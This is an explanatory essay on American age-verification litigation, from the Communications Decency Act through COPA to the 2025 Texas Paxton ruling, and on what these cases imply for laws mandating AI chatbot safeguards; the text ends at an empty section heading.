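# Age Verification Litigation and the Constitutionality of Mandated AI Safeguards

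## How American courts review a law that restricts speech

Age verification litigation consists of American court cases about laws that require people to prove their age before they can access certain speech, most of it online. Congress passed the first such law for the internet in 1996. Legislatures have written more since then, and publishers and website operators have continued to challenge them in court. The suits rely on the First Amendment to the United States Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and binds the states as well as Congress. Challengers usually argue that an age check meant for children also burdens adults, who have a right to the material it restricts.

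Legislators are now drafting comparable duties for AI systems. *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (Axios, April 2026) describes a Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, that would require AI companies to build "family accounts" so that parents can control how their children use chatbots. Axios called the bill an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive the First Amendment challenges that many state bills on children's online safety have faced.

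### Governments and companies

The First Amendment limits what governments may do about speech but does not limit private companies. In *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), two producers sued the private nonprofit that runs Manhattan's public-access television channels after it aired their film and later suspended them from its services. A federal appeals court treated the nonprofit as a government actor, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh opened the opinion with the rule that the Free Speech Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors." There are narrow exceptions, such as when a private body exercises a power that traditionally only governments held.

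A developer that voluntarily trains its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents raises no First Amendment issue, even if the refusals are clumsy and frustrate many chemistry students. A statute requiring the same refusals would raise one, and the developer may well be the one to challenge it.

These statutory duties take several forms. A *mandated refusal* is a duty on an AI developer or operator to keep a system from producing a given kind of output, such as descriptions of suicide methods. A *filter mandate* is a duty to screen content or output and block what falls in a listed category. For example, an image generator might have to run every finished picture through a classifier and withhold any that show a real person undressed. An *identity check* is a duty to establish who a user is, or how old, before giving access. A companion app, for instance, might have to confirm that a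 new customer is an adult before the first conversation. The CHATBOT Act's family accounts would probably require some check of this kind, since a company can hardly put children's accounts under their parents' control without learning which users are children.

Age checks are the nearest precedent for mandated AI safeguards because they too require an intermediary, such as a newsagent, website or app store, to screen many lawful users in order to stop some harmful access. For thirty years, American courts have been deciding how much of this burden lawful users must accept online and what evidence is needed to justify it.

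### Speech or conduct

Suppose a state worries about teenagers with eating disorders and passes a law requiring any website that publishes instructions for fasting longer than 24 hours to first verify that the visitor is 18 or older.

A judge first asks whether the law regulates speech or conduct. A ban on selling diet pills to minors regulates conduct because it applies to a sale, while the fasting law regulates speech because it applies to text and video. Calling the fasting law a nutrition safety act would not change that.

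In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, challenged a Colorado law that barred licensed counselors from practicing "conversion therapy" with minors, meaning attempts to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that therapy is conduct because it is treatment, and that a law mostly governing conduct should get lenient review even when it restricts some speech. Eight Supreme Court justices disagreed. "The First Amendment is no word game," Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for them. The review depends on whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand.

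Gorsuch recognized two cases in which a law's effect on speech is only incidental. In the first, the speech is tied to conduct that is separately unlawful, such as an offer to sell contraband. In the second, the law restricts conduct for reasons unrelated to any message, as when a city applies a ban on outdoor fires to a protester who burns a flag. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting alone, thought the majority had ignored the setting. She wrote that Chiles "is not speaking in the ether" but treating children under a state license, and that states have always regulated treatment. The majority worried about how far that reasoning would extend, since teaching and protesting are activities too.

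Even when a court agrees that a law regulates conduct, the lawyers defending it cannot be sure which test the court will apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) cites two federal appeals court decisions, issued on the same day, that applied different tests even though both courts called the burden on speech incidental. The Eighth Circuit applied an intermediate test to a state law against providing certain gender transition procedures to minors or referring minors for them. The Sixth Circuit applied the most lenient test to a licensing law for online auctioneers.

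### Content-based and content-neutral laws

If the law does regulate speech, the judge asks whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what the speech says. A limit on loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral because it applies equally to a political candidate and an ice-cream van. The fasting law is content-based because it covers a page about a three-day fast but not a page about running a marathon. A court will also treat a neutrally worded law as content-based if the government can justify it only by pointing to the content of the speech.

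Courts are even stricter with laws that restrict only one side of a debate. If the fasting law covered pages recommending long fasts but not pages condemning them, it would discriminate by viewpoint, which governments may almost never do. Colorado's law had this defect because it let a counselor help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result in *Chiles* but wrote separately that if Colorado had passed a law that named a subject without taking a side, it would have raised "a different and more difficult question." She would reserve the strictest test for laws that carry a realistic risk of official censorship of ideas, and she noted that the Supreme Court had recently declined to apply it to a content-based but viewpoint-neutral trademark rule. Her view could matter a good deal for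 AI statutes, because many of them will name a topic, such as suicide methods, without taking a position on it. But an opinion joined by only two justices isn't binding, and Kagan was writing about doctors' and counselors' offices.

Some categories of speech have long had no First Amendment protection: obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement, and speech integral to a crime. A state may generally ban such speech because of its content. Fasting instructions don't fall into any of these categories, and the justices are very reluctant to add new ones. Colorado asked for something like a new category, for speech that amounts to substandard care, and Gorsuch replied that the state needed persuasive evidence of a long tradition of such regulation and had none.

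### The three tests

These answers determine which test the judge applies. Justice Clarence Thomas described the three tests together in his majority opinion in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check requirement for pornographic websites.

Courts normally apply *strict scrutiny* to content-based laws that restrict protected speech. Such a law must be "the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling state interest." Courts normally apply *intermediate scrutiny* to content-neutral laws, and to some laws that burden protected speech only incidentally. Such a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not "burden substantially more speech than necessary." *Rational-basis review* applies to laws that restrict only unprotected speech, or that affect no fundamental right. A court upholds such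 a law if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could supply a reason for it.

The burden of proof depends on which test the court applies. The Congressional Research Service explains that under strict and intermediate scrutiny, the government must prove that the law meets the test. Under rational-basis review, the government does not have to prove anything, and the challenger loses if the judge can think of a sensible reason for the law.

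Much of the dispute is over how closely a law fits its purpose. A law is *narrowly tailored* if it restricts little speech beyond what its purpose requires. A *less restrictive alternative* is another way of serving that purpose that restricts less speech. Under strict scrutiny, one good alternative can be enough to defeat a law. Once the challenger proposes one, the government must show that it would be less effective. The federal government lost a case in 2004 because it had not shown that filtering software installed by parents would protect children less effectively than the disputed law.

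Under intermediate scrutiny, a law can survive even if a less restrictive alternative exists. It is enough that the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the law, and that no substantial part of the burden on speech fails to serve that aim. A judge must uphold a law that meets this test even if another policy seems plainly better. The law may also leave gaps, since a legislature may address one part of a problem and leave the rest for later.

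Laws that restrict speech rarely survive strict scrutiny at the Supreme Court. Thomas wrote that the Court had only once held that a law triggered the test under the First Amendment and passed it. That was in 2010, when the justices upheld a ban on material support for foreign terrorist organizations and deferred heavily to the executive branch on national security. Kagan, dissenting in *Paxton*, called the test "highly rigorous but not fatal" and thought the Texas law itself might pass. She argued that a state with no better option should win.

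### One statute under each test

Under rational-basis review, a court would uphold the fasting law with little analysis. A legislator could reasonably suppose that some teenagers with eating disorders follow fasting instructions, and that an age check would keep some of them away. The state would not need a study to support either assumption.

Under intermediate scrutiny, protecting adolescents from self-starvation is surely an important interest, and the state can argue that the law would keep some of them from finding the instructions. But the fast of Yom Kippur lasts about 25 hours, so a synagogue's guide to keeping it would need an age gate, and so would a hospital's page on how to fast safely for several days. A judge might find that this burdens substantially more speech than necessary. If the legislature exempted religious and medical pages, the law would probably survive, and it wouldn't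 matter that parents could have installed a filter instead.

Under strict scrutiny, the state's interest may well be compelling. But the challengers will propose alternatives, such as filters on children's devices, a warning at the top of the page, or better health teaching in schools, and the state must produce evidence that each would do less for teenagers than the age check does. The state will very likely fail to produce that evidence.

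A court would most likely apply strict scrutiny, because the law singles out protected speech by its subject. The state's best chance is therefore to persuade the court to classify the law in a way that avoids strict scrutiny, before the court considers the evidence on eating disorders.

In *Paxton*, each court used a different test to review the Texas law. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age check, the appeals court applied rational-basis review and let it stand, and the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it.

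### Obscenity and material "harmful to minors"

Most age-check laws have dealt with sexual material, for which the line between protected and unprotected speech depends on the audience. For the general public, the Supreme Court set that line in *Miller v. California* (1973), which arose after Marvin Miller mass-mailed unsolicited brochures advertising illustrated sex books. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion replaced a test that had required prosecutors to show that a work was "utterly without redeeming social value," which he considered almost impossible to prove.

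Under *Miller* a work is obscene only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex;
- it depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines;
- taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

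A jury may judge prurience and offensiveness by the standards of its own community rather than a national standard. The condition about serious value protects a great deal of material. Burger gave the example of medical textbooks, which have to be graphic to be useful. Most pornography that adults can lawfully buy is not obscene, so adults have a First Amendment right to it.

Children have narrower rights than adults, under a case older than *Miller*. In October 1965 Sam Ginsberg, who ran a stationery store on Long Island, sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. The magazines were not obscene for adults, but New York had made it a crime to knowingly sell anyone under 17 pictures of nudity that were "harmful to minors," and a judge convicted him.

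In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld Ginsberg's conviction for selling sexual magazines to a minor. Justice William Brennan wrote that a state may adjust the definition of obscenity for minors, both to support parents in raising their children and to serve its own interest in young people's welfare. He also noted that Ginsberg could still stock the magazines and sell them to adults, and that parents could buy them for their children. Adults' access was essential to the result because the Court had held in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957) that a state may not keep from adults what is unfit only for children.

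New York's law also excused a seller who made an "honest mistake" about a buyer's age, if he had made a reasonable attempt to learn it. That gave shopkeepers a good reason to ask for proof, which was an early form of the age checks that legislatures later required of websites.

Brennan's wording predates *Miller*, so the modern standard combines the two cases. Material is *harmful to minors* if, taken as a whole and under contemporary community standards, it appeals to the prurient interest of minors; if it shows specifically defined sexual conduct in a way that is patently offensive for minors; and if, taken as a whole, it lacks serious value for minors. It is unsettled which minors the test refers to, which matters because a work might have serious value for a 17-year-old and none for a six-year-old. The Supreme Court left the question open in 2025, though Thomas doubted that one can sensibly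 speak of a very young child's prurient interest and suggested that a court may have to take an adolescent's point of view.

In *Ginsberg*, the legislature had little evidence for its finding that such magazines impair the moral development of the young, and Justice Brennan acknowledged it was "very doubtful" that the finding was accepted science. But the First Amendment did not protect the sale of this material to minors, so the Supreme Court asked only whether the finding was irrational and held that it was not.

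California tried the same approach for violent video games and lost in 2011. Its law copied much of the harmful-to-minors formula, but speech about violence isn't obscene, so the justices applied strict scrutiny and refused to defer to the legislature's reading of competing psychological studies. According to the Congressional Research Service, obscenity is still the only kind of speech for which the justices have let legislatures set different content limits for adults and minors. A state that wants to keep teenagers from a chatbot's talk of self-harm, or from an emotionally manipulative companion, would therefore probably face strict scrutiny too if a court treats that output as protected speech. The state would need strong evidence, and there isn't much yet. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders, 2026) reports that much of what is known about these interactions comes from short-term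 studies or from the companies themselves.

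## Why the first federal age checks failed, 1996 to 2009

Congress tried twice in the 1990s to extend the age rules for magazine sales to the internet, but website operators at the time could not see their customers and ask for proof of age, as a shopkeeper like Sam Ginsberg could. Courts blocked both statutes. The second case lasted ten years and went to a full trial, at which the two sides compared age checks with filtering software that parents could install.

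### The Communications Decency Act

President Bill Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act (CDA) in February 1996. One provision made it a crime to knowingly transmit "obscene or indecent" messages to anyone under 18. Another banned sending or displaying to a minor anything that depicted sexual or excretory activities or organs "in terms patently offensive as measured by contemporary community standards." The maximum penalty was two years in jail and a $250,000 fine, according to the ACLU of Kansas' *Reno v. ACLU* (2021).

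The CDA offered age checks as a defense but did not require them. According to the official summary of the case, which Lexing (2014) reprints, a speaker could escape liability by taking effective, good-faith steps to keep minors out, or by requiring proof of age such as a verified credit card or an adult identification number.

In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that the restrictions on indecent and patently offensive speech were unconstitutional. The Court left the ban on sending obscene messages to minors in place.

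The CDA failed partly because it was vague. Congress had defined neither "indecent" nor "patently offensive," and a speaker who guessed wrong could go to prison. Stevens doubted that anyone could safely assume that a serious discussion of birth control, homosexuality or prison rape was legal. The government replied that "patently offensive" came from the *Miller* test for obscenity. But the CDA left out other conditions that limit the phrase in *Miller*, such as the exception for work with serious value.

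The larger problem was the burden on adults. Anyone who posts to a public discussion group knows that some readers are probably under 18, so a ban on knowingly showing them indecent material is in effect a ban on posting it. Stevens concluded that the CDA suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to send and receive.

Cheap and reliable age checks might have saved the statute, because adults could then have kept communicating with each other while minors were screened out. According to LexPlug's summary of *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the trial court found that most speakers, especially noncommercial ones, had no workable way to verify age. Requiring a card would also have shut out adults without one. The government suggested that speakers could instead tag their indecent pages so that software could block them, but the software to read the tags did not exist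 yet.

The government's best precedent was a 1978 ruling, written by Stevens, that let the Federal Communications Commission reprimand a radio station for broadcasting George Carlin's monologue on "filthy words" in the afternoon. Stevens now explained why it did not help the government. Broadcasters use scarce frequencies and have always worked under government supervision, and a listener who turns the dial may hear something offensive without warning. The internet had no such scarcity or history, and its users seldom came across sexual material by accident. The First Amendment Encyclopedia explains that the new decision gave online speech the same high protection as print.

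Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, wrote separately and was more sympathetic to Congress. She saw the CDA as an attempt to create adult zones on the internet, much as states keep minors out of adult bookstores and bars. In her view, such zoning is constitutional if adults can still get in and minors have no right to the material. She compared an online age check to a bouncer checking driver's licenses at a nightclub. But most of the internet had no way to check age in 1997, so speakers could comply only by staying silent, and she agreed that most of the CDA's restrictions failed for that reason. She would have upheld the law where an adult knowingly sends indecent messages only to minors. Her objection depended on the technology of the day, so better age checks could remove it.

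### The Child Online Protection Act

Congress tried again in October 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA). Judge Lowell Reed (2007), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales*, traced the law's main limits to the criticisms in *Reno*. COPA covered material "harmful to minors," defined much as in *Miller*, instead of "indecent" speech. It applied only to the World Wide Web, which excluded email, chat rooms and newsgroups, and only to communications made "for commercial purposes." It protected people under 17 instead of under 18. The basic criminal penalty fell to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine.

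Age checks were again a defense. A publisher could require a credit card, debit account or adult access code, accept a digital certificate that verified age, or take any other reasonable measure that the technology of the time allowed. The House committee behind the bill wanted commercial pornographers to put explicit images "behind the counter."

Before COPA passed, the Department of Justice warned in a letter of October 5, 1998, that children would still find pornography in newsgroups and on countless foreign sites, and that enforcing the law could draw prosecutors away from child pornography cases.

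COPA also reached further than the House committee's description suggests. A site could count as commercial if it regularly carried harmful material and hoped to profit from it, even if it was free to use and earned money only from advertising. The plaintiffs, who were not pornographers, sued the day after the signing. By the time of the trial they included the online magazines Salon and Nerve, a condom retailer, and Heather Corinna, whose site Scarleteen offered sex education to teenagers. Reed blocked the law with a preliminary injunction in February 1999.

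The appeals first focused on COPA's use of "community standards." The local standards that *Miller* allows work reasonably well for a bookshop, but a web publisher in San Francisco can't easily keep a page out of a small town in Tennessee. In 2000, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbors, held that this problem alone made COPA unconstitutional, because the least tolerant community could set the rule for the whole country.

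The Supreme Court disagreed in 2002. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* gives the vote as eight to one, but the eight justices differed over their reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas thought that a publisher who disliked a community's standards could choose a medium that didn't reach it, but only two colleagues joined that part of his opinion. Justice Stevens dissented because he feared the law would make it a crime to post online whatever was offensive "in a puritan village." The majority decided only that the reference to community standards did not by itself invalidate the law, and it left the injunction in place while the lower court considered the remaining issues.

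### Filters as a less restrictive alternative

The case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court two years later. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), five justices upheld the preliminary injunction against COPA and sent the case back for trial. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the opinion, and Thomas joined it. In 2025, Thomas wrote the decision upholding the Texas age check and distinguished the 2004 ruling.

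Kennedy applied strict scrutiny. The plaintiffs had proposed that Congress encourage parents to use filters instead. A filter restricts speech only where someone has installed it, so an adult without children never encounters it, and a parent can switch it off. COPA would have put a check in front of every visitor and threatened the publisher with prison. The government, not the plaintiffs, had to prove that filters would protect children less well than COPA, and it had not done so. Showing that filters had flaws was not enough.

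Kennedy thought filters were probably more effective than COPA's age checks. A filter can block a page from any country, whereas COPA did nothing about foreign sites, and a witness had estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from overseas. American pornographers could also avoid COPA by moving abroad. Some minors could pass an age check with their own credit cards. Filters could cover email as well as the web. In 2000, a commission Congress had set up to compare the methods gave filters on a provider's server 7.4 for effectiveness and filters on a home computer 6.5, against 5.9 for adult identification services and 5.5 for credit cards.

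The government objected that Congress could not force parents to use filters. Kennedy answered that Congress could encourage their use, for instance by giving schools and libraries strong incentives, which the Court had allowed a year earlier. He also wrote that the decision left Congress free to regulate. The evidence about the internet was five years old, and at trial the government could still try to prove that COPA was the least restrictive means.

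Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Rehnquist and O'Connor. He accepted strict scrutiny but thought Kennedy should have compared filters alone with filters plus age checks. Parents could already buy filters when Congress passed COPA, Breyer reasoned, and children were still seeing pornography. "It is always less restrictive to do nothing than to do something," he wrote, but he argued that leaving things as they were was not another way of solving the problem.

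Breyer listed four weaknesses in the filters of 2004. They let some pornography through, because they relied on words and could not tell an obscene picture from the Venus de Milo. They cost a family about $40. They needed parents who were willing and able to supervise, but at least five million school-age children were home alone at some point each week, and others visited friends with more lenient parents. They also blocked a good deal of harmless material. Breyer added that even if every foreign site ignored COPA, the law would still deal with the other 60% of commercial pornography.

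Kennedy refused this comparison because almost any restriction adds something to existing protection, so a court that asked only about the addition could justify nearly any law. Breyer replied that the court would still have to weigh the burden on speech. He considered COPA's burden small because, as he read the law, material that arouses some teenagers and has no serious value for any significant group of them will nearly always be obscene for adults too. On his reading, the law would not cover a safe-sex guide or a novel, and the government had agreed at oral argument that it did not cover the plaintiffs' examples.

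Breyer conceded that *promoting* filters would be a real change of policy. But he argued that a lawyer can always imagine a government program generous enough to work, such as free computers with filters for every family, and he did not think the Constitution required the government to disprove "magic solutions." He pointed out that Congress had studied *Reno* and answered each of its criticisms, and he asked what else it was supposed to do.

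Justice Antonin Scalia, in a dissent no other justice joined, would not have applied strict scrutiny. He thought Congress could ban commercial pornography entirely, so it could also require an age check.

### The trial findings of 2007

Reed heard the evidence over four weeks in the fall of 2006 and ruled in March 2007. He found that filters generally blocked about 95% of sexually explicit material, a figure from the plaintiffs' expert, Lorrie Cranor. Other tests gave similar results. In an Australian study, AOL's filter and some others blocked close to 100% of pornography and erotica on the setting for children under 12, and about 90% on the setting for ages 13 to 15. *Consumer Reports* found that the weakest product it tested blocked 88%.

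The government's own experts, Philip Stark and Paul Mewett, tested AOL's filter and several others on three samples of web pages. Their results varied much more:

| Sample of pages | Explicit pages blocked: AOL | Explicit pages blocked: other filters | Other pages wrongly blocked: AOL | Other pages wrongly blocked: other filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the most popular searches | 98.7% | 87.4–98.6% | 19.6% | 2.9–32.8% |
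| Results of randomly chosen searches | 93.8% | 56.6–90% | 12.5% | 0–20.7% |
| Random pages from search engine indexes | 91.1–91.4% | 39.8–87.6% | 22.3–23.6% | 0.4–21.9% |

Reed accepted the figures for explicit pages but not those for wrongly blocked ones. Mewett could not always set a filter to block only sexual material. AOL's "mature teen" setting, for example, also blocked violence, and Mewett sometimes counted a correctly blocked violent page as an error. This criticism is fair, but the figures for explicit pages may also be affected, because a filter on a stricter setting probably catches more pornography. An earlier government study of three other filters found overblocking rates between about 5% and 11%.

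Even a filter with a low error rate can block more harmless pages than explicit ones. Reed found that only a little over 1% of web pages were sexually explicit. If a filter wrongly blocked 5% of the rest, out of 10,000 random pages it would block about 495 harmless ones and at most 100 or so explicit ones. Reed thought wrongly blocked pages mattered less than missed pornography, since a parent could add a blocked site to a list of permitted ones. That answer works for voluntary software at home, where the person affected, or at least their parent, can correct the error.

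The plaintiffs' expert found that 32% of adult membership sites and 58% of free adult sites came from outside the United States. In Stark's samples, 55.8% of the explicit pages in Google's index and 44.4% of those in MSN's were foreign. Reed concluded that the foreign share was about half. He also found that the American share of free adult sites had dropped from 60% to 42% in five years.

But Stark also had a much lower figure for searches, where only about 12% of the explicit pages returned were foreign. Reed set this figure aside because an index better shows how much material exists. It is not obvious that he should have, since children are more likely to find pages by searching than by drawing them at random from an index. Reed stressed the most popular pages when he assessed filters. If he had treated foreign sites the same way, he would have found that COPA covered most of the pornography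 children were likely to find.

Reed found no product on the market that could reliably establish a web user's age. Card companies prohibited websites from using credit or debit cards to verify age, and the government's payment expert conceded that cards could not do so because minors had them too. The expert estimated that about 22% of 12- to 17-year-olds had access to a card, not counting some prepaid cards. The plaintiffs said about half of all minors did. Card companies also would not process a payment of zero dollars, so a free site could not run the check without charging its visitors.

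Data verification services compared a visitor's details with public records. Some asked only for a name, street address and zip code, which most children know for at least one parent. The services could ask harder questions for a higher fee, but they still could not tell who was typing. They had little data on people between 17 and 21, so some young adults would have failed the check. They also could not verify foreigners living abroad.

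These services charged between 37 and 97 cents per check. Urban Dictionary, a free online dictionary of slang and one of the sites discussed at trial, had about 40 million visitors in the first ten months of 2006. Checking each one would have cost it between $14.8 million and $38.8 million without a bulk discount. Many visitors would also have left rather than give their names to read about sex, particularly those with embarrassing medical questions.

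Weak age checks made the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) both less effective, because they would stop few determined teenagers, and more restrictive, because they would cost publishers money and drive away readers. Judge Reed had to assess the methods available in 2006. Today's methods are more varied, and their accuracy is a separate question.

### Testing the argument

Evidence at the trial rebutted some of Breyer's objections. Many internet providers now gave filters away, AOL offered its filter free even to nonsubscribers, and Microsoft had built one into its new operating system, Vista. Installation usually took no more than 15 minutes. As a page loaded, newer filters analyzed its links, layout and image sizes as well as its words, so they depended less on keywords than Breyer had assumed.

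His point about parents was harder to answer. A filter that blocks 95% of pornography works only on a computer where it is installed, and Reed's findings do not give the share of families who used filters. Reed found that 85% of parents with AOL's controls were highly satisfied, but those parents had already chosen to use them. A filter at home also did not help a child at a friend's house.

Suppose that half of all children have a filter that blocks 95% of explicit pages, and the other half have none. On average, a child can then open 52.5% of the explicit pages on the web. If half of all explicit pages are American and COPA's age checks work perfectly on them, adding COPA cuts the figure to about 26%. This is Breyer's comparison, and it favors COPA. Kennedy would instead compare COPA alone, which leaves 50% of the pages open, with filters for every child, which leave 5%, and that comparison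 favors filters.

I think neither comparison is quite right, because the plaintiffs proposed that Congress *promote* filters. A court should therefore ask how many more families would adopt them. With these numbers, promotion would have to raise adoption from 50% to about 78% to match a COPA that worked perfectly. Given what Reed found about age checks, it could fall well short of 78% and still match the actual law. But nobody had proved that a campaign would persuade even that smaller number of families.

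This uncertainty decided the case because the government had the burden of proof. Reed listed steps Congress could take, such as training parents, subsidizing filters for poor families, or requiring internet providers to offer them. The government had not shown that these steps would protect children less well than COPA, or how well COPA itself would work. It had brought fewer than 20 standalone obscenity prosecutions between 2000 and 2005, which suggested to Reed that it would seldom enforce COPA either. A mandate can therefore fail strict scrutiny because voluntary filters are available, even when there is little evidence about families' behavior.

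Reed also thought that Congress had left itself few options. The CDA had covered too much of the internet, but COPA covered only the web, which made it less effective than a filter that could also screen email and chat. He called this a "conundrum" for the government and did not count COPA's narrower coverage against it, but COPA still lost.

Reed also found the statute vague and overbroad. A "minor" could be three or sixteen, so a publisher could not know which child's interests to consider. *Miller* requires a court to judge a work as a whole, but on the web the whole might be one picture, a page, or an entire site with everything it links to. Breyer had tried to avoid such problems by reading the law narrowly. Reed concluded that the text didn't allow that reading and permanently blocked the law's enforcement.

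The government appealed, arguing again that no less restrictive alternative would be equally effective. On July 22, 2008, a unanimous Third Circuit panel affirmed the ruling, holding that COPA failed strict scrutiny and was also vague and overbroad (Davis Wright Tremaine, *3rd Circuit Invalidates Child Online Protection Act*, 2008). According to Stanford CIS (2008), the panel also upheld Reed's findings about filters. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's last appeal in January 2009 (EPIC, *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Internet Censorship Appeal*, 2009), and COPA never took effect. The refusal set no precedent, and the justices never ruled on the trial evidence. Their only decision about filters and COPA was the preliminary one of 2004.

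## Why the Supreme Court upheld the Texas age check in 2025

For two decades, the 2004 decision on the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) remained the Supreme Court's most recent ruling on children and online pornography. State legislatures revived the age check in the meantime. On June 27, 2025, the Court upheld Texas's version by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. At least 21 other states had similar laws by then.

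### The Texas law

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1181* (2023) covers any business that knowingly and intentionally publishes material on a website, if more than one-third of that material is sexual material harmful to minors. Like COPA, the act defines such material by adapting the *Miller* obscenity test to minors. A covered business must verify that each visitor is at least 18. The House passed the bill 141 to 0 and the Senate passed it 31 to 0. One member voted against it when the House approved the Senate's amendments.

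The one-third threshold is based on the proportion of a site's content that is explicit. A site with 400 explicit clips among 1,000 has to check ages, while a social network with four million among 100 million does not. The act does not explain how to measure the proportion, and Tech Policy Press' *How Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Will Change Tech Policy* raises the question of whether to count uploaded media or individual pages. Kansas set its threshold at 25%, and South Dakota's law has none. Texas exempts news reporting, as well as search engines, internet providers and cloud services that only connect people to material they did not create.

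A visitor can prove age with a government-issued ID or with "transactional data," such as mortgage, education or employment records. The act also accepts digital identification, but Texas did not issue any. Neither the website nor an outside company that runs the check may keep identifying information.

The state attorney general enforces these duties through civil suits. A site can owe up to $10,000 for each day it operates without age checks, $10,000 each time it retains a visitor's information, and up to $250,000 more if minors get in. A site that ignored the age check for 30 days and let minors in could owe $550,000.

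A separate provision required covered sites to display health warnings, in 14-point type or larger, under the name of the state's health department. The warnings included statements that pornography "weakens brain function" and that it increases demand for prostitution and child exploitation. Sites also had to put the number of a federal mental health helpline on every page.

The Supreme Court ruled on the law before Texas extended the age check beyond websites. Since September 2025, the check has also applied to publicly available applications for creating sexual material harmful to minors, according to Counsel Stack's *Texas § 129B.002*. The amending act, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581*, added the term "artificial sexual material harmful to minors."

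### The lower courts

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the pornography industry, challenged the 2023 law together with several website operators and a performer. On August 31, 2023, the day before the law was due to take effect, Judge David Alan Ezra issued a preliminary injunction against it. He applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted protected speech according to its content. The challengers conceded that Texas had a compelling interest, but Ezra thought the state could serve that interest by encouraging parents to install filters. According to a comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), he also found that the law left out too much pornography, covered too much other speech, and was unclear about its scope.

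The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, voted two to one in March 2024 to lift the injunction against the age check. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, Judge Jerry Smith (2024) relied on *Ginsberg v. New York*, the 1968 case about the Long Island shopkeeper. The Supreme Court had applied rational-basis review in that case, even though a careful shopkeeper would have had to ask adults for proof of age. Smith admitted that the Texas law was "very similar to COPA," which the Court had reviewed under strict scrutiny in 2004. But he thought the justices had only assumed that strict scrutiny applied, because the federal government had not disputed it.

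Smith had more trouble with *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). The justices struck down a law that confined many sexual cable channels to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., holding that a law burdening speech because of its content gets the same scrutiny as a ban. Smith answered that adults in Texas could watch as much pornography as they liked, at any hour, once they had proved their age. He also wrongly claimed that *Playboy* came before *Reno*, the 1997 internet case, and argued that a broad reading of *Playboy* would make parts of *Reno* inexplicable.

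The panel applied a stricter test to the health warnings than to the age check, which affected how it treated the evidence. For the age check, Smith needed only to find that the legislature had not been irrational, and he cited studies, including one that linked boys' use of explicit material to lower school grades six months later. Texas had to show more for the health warnings because they forced businesses to publish a message. Smith found the experts too divided on whether pornography harms the brain, so the panel kept the warnings blocked. He added that a warning behind an age check would presumably reach no minors, and that few children would understand "desensitizes brain reward circuits." Texas did not appeal that part of the ruling.

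Judge Patrick Higginbotham, dissenting on the age check, would have applied strict scrutiny and kept the injunction. The Supreme Court then refused the challengers' request to suspend the Fifth Circuit's ruling, so Texas could enforce the age check while the justices considered the case.

### From a power over minors to an "incidental" burden

Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion began with the settled rule that a state may bar minors, but not adults, from material that is obscene for minors. He traced the rule to nineteenth-century statutes against publications that corrupted "the morals of youth."

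Thomas then argued, quoting James Madison, that a power to do something includes the ordinary means of doing it. He drew an analogy to the death penalty, reasoning that because the Constitution permits executions, it must permit some way of carrying them out. Texas requires proof of age for tobacco, tattoos and fireworks, and also for marriage, voter registration and handgun licenses, which involve fundamental rights. Most states require it for sexual material sold in shops, and the challengers' own lawyer conceded that such a requirement is "almost surely" constitutional.

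Thomas also considered the check a practical necessity. Few shopkeepers can tell a 16-year-old from a 17-year-old by sight, and a website cannot see its visitors at all, so without a duty to ask, a seller could plead ignorance of a buyer's age.

Thomas concluded that nobody, adult or child, has a right to see this material without first proving their age. He accepted that adults have a right to the material itself and that an age check burdens that right. But because adults "have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification," he considered the burden only incidental, a side effect of regulating something the First Amendment does not protect. He compared the case to *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which a man had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a ban on destroying draft cards because it regulated conduct and affected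 the protest only incidentally.

Thomas also objected to the other two tests. He reasoned that if strict scrutiny applied to websites' age checks, it would apply to shops' age checks too. He thought strict scrutiny protects speech only if almost every law fails it, so judges would have to either strike down the shops' checks or weaken the test. He thought rational-basis review was too weak, because a legislature could disguise censorship as an age check. Texas had conceded at oral argument that it could not require an affidavit from the visitor's biological parent as proof of age. Thomas thought courts could strike down such a requirement under intermediate scrutiny but not under rational-basis review.

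### Distinguishing *Reno* and the COPA ruling

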